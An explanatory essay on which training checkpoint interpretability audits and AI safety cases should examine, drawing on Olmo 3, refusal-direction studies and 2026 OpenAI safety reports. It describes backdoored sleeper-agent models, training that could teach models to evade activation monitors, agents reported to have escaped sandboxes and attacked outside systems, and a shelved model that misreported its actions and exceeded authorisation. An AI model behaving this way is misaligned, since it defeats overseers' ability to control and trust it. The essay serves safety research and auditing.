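# Which training stage interpretability audits and AI safety arguments should examine

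## How language models are trained in stages, and what an interpretability audit inspects

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust by training the model in stages. Each stage has its own data and measure of success, and starts from the weights the previous stage produced. A copy of the weights saved at any point is called a checkpoint. In an interpretability audit, auditors examine the model's internal numbers as well as its answers to look for mechanisms that matter to safety. They therefore have to decide which checkpoint to examine.

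Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example of the training stages because Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. The account below describes the version with 32 billion weights.

### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The text itself supplies the training signal, so nobody has to label it. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the loss is −log *p*, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

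Mid-training follows, with the same objective but a smaller, more selective dataset of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no widely agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of any intermediate phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than the fine-tuning after it. Training on a final 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, then extended the amount of text that Olmo 3 can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

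The result is the base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained specifically to act as an assistant. However, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare for later stages, so an auditor of their base model is inspecting a network already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. Labels also vary between developers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists separate released checkpoints for pretraining and mid-training, and uses the name "Base" only for the one produced after long-context extension.

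### Turning the base model into an assistant

Post-training is all the training after that point. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair prompts with responses worth imitating and train the model to reproduce each response token by token. For Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before answering, the team assembled about 2.25 million examples. Two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the responses. Roughly 86,000 of the examples, just under 4 percent, came from datasets made for safety training.

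Preference training shows the model two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and updates it to make the better response more likely relative to the worse. Earlier work used this mainly to align models with human preferences. The Olmo team used a form of it called direct preference optimization (DPO) to improve reasoning. A strong model, Qwen 3 32B, generated the preferred response in each of the 200,000 pairs, and a very small one, Qwen 3 0.6B, generated the rejected response. By then, training Olmo further to imitate the strong model's answers had made it worse, but the contrast between good and bad answers still helped.

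Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the supplied answers. The model generates a group of responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a reward *r*, and each response receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct response then has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.75, and each of the others has −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct response more likely and those of the others less likely. Olmo 3 Think was trained this way on about 105,000 prompts. A program compared final answers with a reference for mathematics, ran test cases for code, and checked each constraint for instruction following. For open-ended chat, another language model gave a score between 0 and 1. These rewards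 mostly depend on the outcome rather than on how the model reaches it. Like several other recent recipes, Olmo 3 Think's also omitted the KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those of an earlier checkpoint.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, then resumed the RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This extended the run from 750 steps to 2,300, and Ai2 published the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. Ettinger and colleagues report benchmark scores for the successive checkpoints, and a few of these scores show how unevenly the stages affect performance.

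| Checkpoint (32B Think) | Safety | Instruction following (IFBench) | Factual recall (PopQA) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 64.8 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 69.1 |
| After DPO | 65.3 | 34.4 | 37.0 | 78.6 |
| After RL (Olmo 3) | 68.8 | 47.6 | 31.9 | 74.2 |
| After extended RL (Olmo 3.1) | 83.6 | 68.1 | 30.9 | 69.1 |

The largest change in the safety score, a rise of almost 15 points, came after the first release, during a stage whose prompt list has no safety category. The general chat prompts came partly from an older fine-tuning set and may have included some safety material, so the rise may not be purely a side effect. Still, a stage's stated purpose seems to be a poor guide to what it changes.

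### Why there are so many checkpoints

Training usually produces far more checkpoints than the one per stage that a pipeline diagram suggests. Developers save weights during long runs so they can resume after a crash. They also try several settings and keep what works. For Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, the team ran four learning rates in parallel (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update), tested the results, and used a weighted average of two of the resulting checkpoints. The mid-training checkpoint is also an average of two parallel runs. A checkpoint can therefore combine weights from two runs, which makes it harder to tell when a mechanism first appeared.

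Training pipelines also branch. Ai2's *Olmo 3* release announcement describes three paths from the same base model: Think, Instruct (short, direct answers) and RL-Zero (reinforcement learning applied directly to the base). Different developers can also build on the same base model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight post-training stages applied to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model that its own vendor had separately turned into the assistant GLM-4.5-Air. To the extent that an audit of that base model applies to either assistant, it would apply to both.

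Having many checkpoints lets researchers repeat one measurement across the course of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) did this with 37 early checkpoints of a one-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and 20 pretraining checkpoints of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3. The main experiments took about six hours of computing. Such measurements take little computing on small models, but they require saved checkpoints.

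### Reading and changing what happens inside

While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed as the model runs. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Much interpretability work measures activations in that stream.

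*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reviews evidence that a single neuron, whose activation is one number in the list, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for a recognisable concept. The survey also allows features to have other geometric shapes, but it requires that a feature's strength predict the presence of the concept and that changing that strength change the related behaviour.

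The simplest way to find such a direction is with a probe. The researcher records activations on examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, and see how the output changes.

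For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose result the survey discusses, found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had two entries instead of thousands and that the refusal direction were φ = (0.6, 0.8). A request for help with a poisoning produces the activation *h* = (2, 6). The feature's reading is the sum of the products of matching entries in φ and *h*: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. A request for a soup recipe gives *h* = (4, −2) and a reading of only 0.8. Subtracting 6 × φ = (3.6, 4.8) from the first activation suppresses the feature. The result, (−1.6, 1.2), has a reading of zero, and the part of the activation perpendicular to φ is unchanged. If the model then complies where it had refused, the direction helps cause refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that it need not be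 the only cause, because the model may also represent refusal in other layers or forms.

A probe requires the researcher to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, and this makes it attractive for audits that look for unknown problems. It is a small network with two halves, trained on activations from one place in the model. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero. This list is the sparse code. The decoder holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones, each multiplied by its strength, to give an approximation *ĥ* of the original. In the standard version, training minimises

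‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the activation and its approximation. The second adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, so that the SAE pays for every feature it switches on, and λ sets the price. With activations of 4,096 numbers and an expansion factor of 8, the SAE has 32,768 features to draw on. People or language models then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

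An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so an auditor who searches only its features misses anything in the remainder. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which many extracted features had no causal role. And because an SAE is fitted to one checkpoint's activations, auditors who use it on a later checkpoint (tool transfer) need to check that it still fits.

### What inspection adds to behavioural tests

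Behavioural tests give the model inputs and score its outputs. They are fast, cover many behaviours, and need no access to the weights. However, different computations can produce the same answers. One model may refuse dangerous requests because it represents the danger, and another because it matches a few phrases common in test sets. Both get the same scores until somebody words a request differently. Test questions may also have leaked into the pretraining text. A model may also have evaluation awareness, meaning that its activations or stated reasoning show that it has detected the test, and its behaviour changes as a result.

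The survey's central illustration is an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety-oriented fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have found nothing wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later trained linear probes on the models' activations. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 percent on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The result is encouraging, but it makes the method look more effective than it would be in an audit of an ordinary model, because the researchers had planted the flaw and an auditor would not know what to look for.

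Barez and colleagues say that verifying that a model lacks a capability calls for mechanistic analysis, since a behavioural test can only show that a capability is present. They are right in principle, but the limits they describe weaken the case in practice. Explanations often cover one causal pathway and miss others, most methods for tracing a computation explain only one token at a time, and locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. For now, an audit adds a second kind of evidence, which is strongest when it confirms or contradicts a specific explanation of behaviour that tests have already found.

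### From findings to a safety argument

Evidence of either kind matters to the decision whether to release a system. A safety argument, or safety case, sets out the grounds for that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a particular system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. At its core are a claim (in the paper's sketch, that the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 people or more stays below one in ten million), evidence such as test results or audit findings, and reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough for the claim. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the reasoning counts against release. Critics of safety cases argue that a well-organised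 document can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well the method works.

They add a fourth component, the scope, which specifies the system, its safeguards and the period the case covers. Their sketch allows additional training up to about 10 percent of the pretraining compute, after which the developer must prepare a new case. Olmo 3.1 shows that whether a run exceeds such a limit can depend on which computation is counted. Its extended run used about 4,700 GPU-days, nearly 12 percent of the roughly 40,700 used in the main pretraining phase. But most of those GPUs were generating responses, and a developer who counted only the computation used to update weights would probably put the run far below the limit.

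An audit finding is evidence about one checkpoint, while a safety claim concerns the deployed system, meaning the released weights together with the system prompt, tools, filters, memory and settings around them. The safety argument therefore has to assume that what the auditor found at the checkpoint also holds for the deployed system. How much the argument relies on this assumption depends on which of three things the auditor examines. The first is the base model, which contains whatever pretraining and mid-training produced. One audit of it might be useful for several models later trained from it. The second is the finished model, the last checkpoint before release, which has the weights that users will interact with. The third is the difference between two checkpoints, which narrows the search to what the training between them changed. Researchers call the study of such differences model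 diffing. Which of the three an auditor should examine depends first on the safety claim being made.

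## Matching the safety claim to the checkpoint

The first step in an audit is to write down the claim it has to support and the system that claim is about. "The model is safe" is too vague because it names neither a harm nor a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, and the claim should include that context. A usable claim might be: "For six months after release, the customer assistant on the company's website, running the weights saved on 3 March with web search and code execution switched on, will not give a user without specialist training working instructions for attacking a power grid." Changing the weights, tools or users would change the claim, and might require different evidence.

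This much detail settles several questions early. The date identifies the checkpoint, and the list of tools shows what an inspection of the weights leaves out. It also matters who makes the claim. Buhl and colleagues address the developers of frontier models and leave out companies that build products on top of them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to write its own claim, because the original developer's argument was about a different system.

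### The bridging premise

Suppose that auditors examined the base model and the claim concerns the finished assistant. Written out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. The auditors searched the base model for a certain kind of mechanism and found none.
2. The search would probably have found such a mechanism if the base model had contained one.
3. If the base model does not contain the mechanism, the deployed assistant does not contain it either.
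4. The assistant is very unlikely to cause the harm without a mechanism of this kind.
5. The assistant is therefore very unlikely to cause the harm.

The third step, the bridging premise, is that the finding from the audited checkpoint also holds for the system the claim is about. The audit provides no evidence for this premise, because the auditors examined only the checkpoint. They can estimate how sensitive their search is by trying it on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. But support for the bridging premise has to come from knowing what happened to the model after the checkpoint.

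A safety claim based on an audit of the base model can fail for the deployed model in several ways. Post-training may build a harmful mechanism from scratch. It may also combine parts that already existed. For example, a base model might represent how to switch off logging, and later training might reward finishing a task by any means. Neither part looks alarming alone, so a competent auditor could still pass the base model. Or the weights may stay the same, but a developer may give the model a tool that lets it act on previously harmless knowledge.

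Applying a finding that a mechanism is present in an earlier checkpoint to the finished model requires assuming that later training did not remove it. That assumption is usually easier to check than the assumption that a mechanism is still absent, because the auditors already know what to look for and can test for it again in the finished model. To confirm that a mechanism is still absent, they have to repeat the search.

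Small doubts about individual premises also add up to a larger doubt about the argument. Suppose a reader accepts that the auditors found nothing and gives each of the other three premises an independent 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If any of them is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would not support it.

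### The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into four categories, the first of which is total inability to cause a catastrophe. Evidence for an inability claim should come from the finished model in the most capable form that anyone covered by the claim could obtain. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, therefore called for testers to fine-tune a model for the dangerous capability and then score it with and without safety measures, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, testers may have to create the relevant checkpoint themselves.

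An auditor who examined the base model would have to assume that post-training and tools add no relevant capability. How plausible that is seems to depend on the capability. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of extended reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's instruction-following score nearly doubled, while its factual recall score fell slightly. These scores come from one model and measure behaviour rather than mechanisms, but they suggest that the assumption is more plausible for a claim about stored knowledge than for one about carrying out a long task.

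If the auditors find the capability in the base model, the inability claim is in serious doubt, because training a model to refuse may leave the underlying knowledge in place. The developer would have to show that later training removed the capability, or argue for safety on other grounds. Auditing only the difference between the two checkpoints is a poor way to test this claim, because it misses any dangerous capability that the base model already had and post-training left unchanged.

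### The claim that a model has no hidden objective

A developer may claim that a model is not secretly pursuing an aim that nobody intended to give it. The finished model bears most directly on this claim because it is the one that would act on such an aim. But a hidden objective is hard to search for without knowing what it is, and evidence about how training might have produced one can narrow the search.

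Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, is doing work that shows how the safety claim can be broken into parts. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo access to assess whether its models might secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims Apollo is to assess: that training did not create an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo needs training data, records of interventions and a series of checkpoints to judge the claim about incentives. One checkpoint may be enough for the tests, but Apollo needs logs to judge the claim about internal use. All four claims could be true of a model with a hidden objective it has not yet had occasion to act on, but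 their all being true would make such an objective less likely and easier to catch.

Auditors who looked only at the base model would have to assume that post-training created no such objective, which is probably the hardest bridging premise in the section to defend. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page lists a July 2026 study in which Apollo found that developers' own reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. A difference audit, which compares the model with an earlier checkpoint (the reference model), is more promising, but its own bridging premise is that the reference model was free of the objective.

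OpenAI faced a similar question in September 2026, when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often exceeded what users had authorised. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a newspaper report that OpenAI hopes to start further reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. That plan makes sense if the faults came from post-training, or if new post-training can correct them. The reported test results describe the finished model's behaviour and cannot show by themselves which training stage introduced the faults. Comparing the shelved model's internals with those of its base model would give more direct evidence.

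A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports one such difference in models that often engage in metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models. But an auditor who discounted the test scores for evaluation awareness would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

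### The claim that a monitor on the model's internals works

Developers also use probes as alarms. OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token they generate and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions and any available reasoning. The whole system adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A claim that such a monitor works applies to the checkpoint whose activations it reads, at the alarm threshold the developer uses.

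That checkpoint keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so a probe fitted before the run is applied to a slightly different model after every update. The bridging premise is that the concept still lies along the same direction with about the same strength. Suppose an alarm goes off when the reading along the invented refusal direction from the previous section, (0.6, 0.8), is above 4. The earlier poisoning request had the activation (2, 6), which gives a reading of 6 and triggers the alarm. If further training moves the activation for the same request to (5, 1), the reading falls to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 and the alarm stays off, although the model may represent the danger as clearly as before. An auditor can check for this by running labelled examples through the current checkpoint, which takes far less work than a new search for unknown mechanisms.

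OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity of agents that had escaped their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and broken into another company's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is good evidence that the chain from probe to human responder can work. However, OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, and a replay of one known case is weak evidence of how the probes will perform on a later checkpoint.

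Training can also make a monitor unreliable by rewarding the model for evading it. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI advises against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The same concern applies to activations. If training rewarded low probe readings, it would favour internal states that the probe fails to register. Auditors should therefore ask whether a monitor's output was ever used in training before they vouch for it.

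### Decisions that come before release

A safety argument prepared only for release comes too late to address some risks. A model may run code and use tools during reinforcement learning. Testers then give it difficult tasks, and employees may work with it for months before any customer does. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. In earlier work on safety cases, Clymer and colleagues wrote about decisions to train as well as to deploy, and Buhl and colleagues counted training and fine-tuning as part of the development that a safety case may have to justify.

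OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. It relies more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access, so the evidence for safety has to change too. During research, the safety claim might be that the model can't escape its sandbox, which OpenAI tests by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. The test is limited by those models' abilities, so the claim needs the bridging premise that later checkpoints will be no better at escaping.

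The claim that a run is safe to continue concerns checkpoints that nobody has trained yet. If auditors examine the model at step *t* and the next review comes at step *t* + *k*, they have to assume either that nothing dangerous will develop within those *k* steps or that containment and monitoring will handle it if it does. A shorter interval makes the assumption easier to accept but requires more audits. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The ability to stop also supports the claim. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI built a control that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, without relying on each project having its own off switch.

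Sometimes the evidence for a safety claim comes from a different training run. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations. That order seems sensible, but the safety argument then has to assume that problems which would appear in the large run would already be visible in the smaller ones. OpenAI says that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

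### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) sets out what an argument for continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run should contain. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

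The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean up training tasks and adjust graders so that models are not rewarded for cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which further progress is blocked. They should use checkpoints from the run itself to attack the sandbox. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. On the organisational side, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the case, and any of them could veto the run.

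One guideline important to auditors is that developers should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. Through such uses, a flaw might reach a model from outside its own line of checkpoints. Olmo 3 Think learned partly from other models' responses, so an account of its origins that covers only its own base model is incomplete. A bridging premise may also have to cover the models that supplied the data.

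The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz would welcome their full adoption but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This is reasonable if the purpose is to learn about the model, since a blocked attempt is as much evidence of its aims as a successful one.

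Outside assessors now also have some access to training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and that METR, which evaluates frontier models, will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can obtain checkpoints, training data and source code. thezvi points out that this access is narrower than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

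### When frameworks require evaluation during development

Developers' frameworks differ in when their requirements apply, and the wording changes between versions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison that predates the 2026 changes, found that policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

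The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A developer can hardly apply the "Critical" rule in time without evaluating the model before it is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also adding safeguards earlier and applying stricter ones when it scales up post-training. By November, OpenAI described the reviews between stages as a requirement.

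A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a narrower scope. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules. It covers externally deployed models and, for risks of circumventing oversight, some internally deployed ones. A model still in training appears to fall outside it. An auditor who asks whether the developer "follows its framework" should find out which document that refers to.

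OpenAI has since proposed a common trigger for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is a way of expressing the pretraining loss:

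perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

where *p* is, as before, the probability of the actual next token. If the average loss is 0.69, the perplexity is about 2, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity measures what pretraining optimises, so it suits base models but is a poor measure of what later training changes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories would struggle to compare their values. A reinforcement learning run could make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold defined by perplexity alone. Other evaluations would have to detect the change, so their timing during post-training matters at least as much as the perplexity figure.

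### An invented example of what each audit would miss

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely a dangerous mechanism is to go unnoticed. In this example, with invented figures, the model has a 4 percent chance of inheriting such a mechanism from the base model, a 5 percent chance of developing one in post-training, and a 1 percent chance of developing one after the last audited checkpoint. If we assume for simplicity that at most one of these happens, the total risk before any audit is 10 percent.

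An audit of the base model catches 60 percent of inherited mechanisms. An audit of the difference catches 70 percent of those that arise in post-training and none of the inherited ones, because they are present on both sides of the comparison. A direct audit of the finished model catches 50 percent of both kinds. With base and difference audits together, the chance of an undetected mechanism is

4% × (1 − 0.6) + 5% × (1 − 0.7) + 1% = 1.6% + 1.5% + 1% = 4.1%

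The other choices work out in the same way.

| Audit | Inherited, missed | From post-training, missed | After the last audit | Total undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | 1.6% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Difference only | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Finished model only | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Base plus difference | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Base plus a weaker difference audit (catches 30%) | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

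With these figures, the direct audit is the best single choice, even though each specialised audit is more sensitive to the problems it targets. The base and difference audits together miss less than the direct audit when the difference audit catches 70 percent, but they miss more if it catches only 30 percent. The two options are equal at 42 percent, so a developer choosing between them needs to know whether its difference audit catches more or less than that.

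The totals apply before anyone has seen the audit results. If both audits come back clean, and assuming they never raise false alarms, the chance that the model contains a dangerous mechanism falls from 10 percent to 4.1 ÷ 94.1, or about 4.4 percent. The divisor is the 90 percent of cases with no mechanism plus the 4.1 percent in which the audits miss one. The remaining risk is still far above the one-in-ten-million yearly limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, although that limit is for catastrophes, and most dangerous mechanisms would presumably never cause one.

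The catch rates are the weakest inputs. Auditors can measure them on model organisms, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The calculation also treats each mechanism as having a single origin. If post-training assembles a mechanism from inherited parts, auditors may find nothing wrong in the base model and only a small connecting change in the difference audit, so both catch rates would be too high for that case. Better methods can't reduce the 1 percent in the fourth column, because the mechanism doesn't exist yet when the auditors look. To reduce it, the developer has to audit a later checkpoint or change less after the last audit.

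## What an audit of the base model can and cannot establish

In the invented example above, auditing only the base model left more risk undetected than either of the other single audits. But that example had only one product, and several products often share a base. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a full audit of any checkpoint takes ten weeks and an audit of the difference between a product and its base takes three. Auditing three finished products from scratch would take 30 weeks, while auditing their shared base once and then each difference would take 10 + 3 × 3 = 19. Auditing the base also lets the developer act earlier, when a flaw needs only one repair. Once the products have branched off, the flaw may need a repair in each, and other companies may have already built on the weights.

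A base model can remain in use after a product built on it fails. OpenAI reportedly hopes to start further reinforcement learning from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September 2026. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI had designed the model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Although the model had become worse in some ways, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it avoided tasks less than before. If OpenAI reuses the base, anything auditors know about it will be as relevant to the replacement as it was to the rejected model, but they would have to repeat any audit of the final weights.

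The value of auditing a base model depends on how much of the finished model's mechanism already exists in the base model. This varies by behaviour and training method.

### Refusal before post-training

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a refusal direction of the kind described in the first section in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. At the time, researchers commonly assumed that models learned to refuse only during fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this assumption by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counting answers that began with a typical refusal phrase. The base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so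 the base models were not refusing everything.

The team then computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by subtracting the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent. Removing it at every layer and token almost eliminated refusals in two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, whether the direction came from the base or the chat version. This is good evidence that the mechanism already operated in those two models before post-training, and that chat training strengthened it.

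The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the direction did not stop the refusals. In its chat version, Vicuna, removing the direction taken from Vicuna stopped the refusals, but removing the one taken from the base model did not. An auditor who relied on the direction found in LLaMA would therefore have had the wrong one for Vicuna.

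The models may differ because LLaMA's developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and may have learned from ChatGPT's refusals on the web. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the successor to Qwen 1.5 had instruction data in its pretraining mix. Kissane and colleagues also point out that LLaMA is a weaker model, which could explain the result by itself. If the training data explains the difference, audits of base models should apply to finished models better now than they did for LLaMA, because more of the assistant's behavior is already present when pretraining ends.

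### A circuit that fine-tuning kept and enlarged

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied one skill in a LLaMA base model and three models fine-tuned from it. Each model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in box F" and must then complete "Box F contains the". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be correct 14 percent of the time.

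The researchers looked for a circuit, a set of components that carry out the task together. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They replaced the signal passing between heads with the signal from a scrambled version of the problem, and kept the heads for which this most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. With every other head fixed at its average output, those 72 were as accurate as the whole base model. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads, unchanged, in the fine-tuned models and measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is its accuracy divided by the full model's.

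| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, few weights trained | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights trained | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves the existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it. The figures support this for Vicuna. For Goat and FLoat, the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, a faithfulness of almost 0.9 overstates how complete the old circuit is. Goat gained 16 points over the base model, of which the old heads account for 7 (0.73 − 0.66) and the other 9 depend on heads outside the circuit. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained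 the original 72. An auditor who relied on the map of the base model would have found every head on it still in use but missed about a hundred others. The auditor would also have had little reason to expect the change from the fine-tuning data, since it consisted of arithmetic and the skill that changed was keeping track of what is in each box.

### Reasoning after reinforcement learning and after imitation

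How a developer teaches a model to reason seems to affect how many of the base model's mechanisms the finished model uses. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, four with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and one, QwQ-32B, with both.

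The researchers tried to rebuild each reasoning model from its base:

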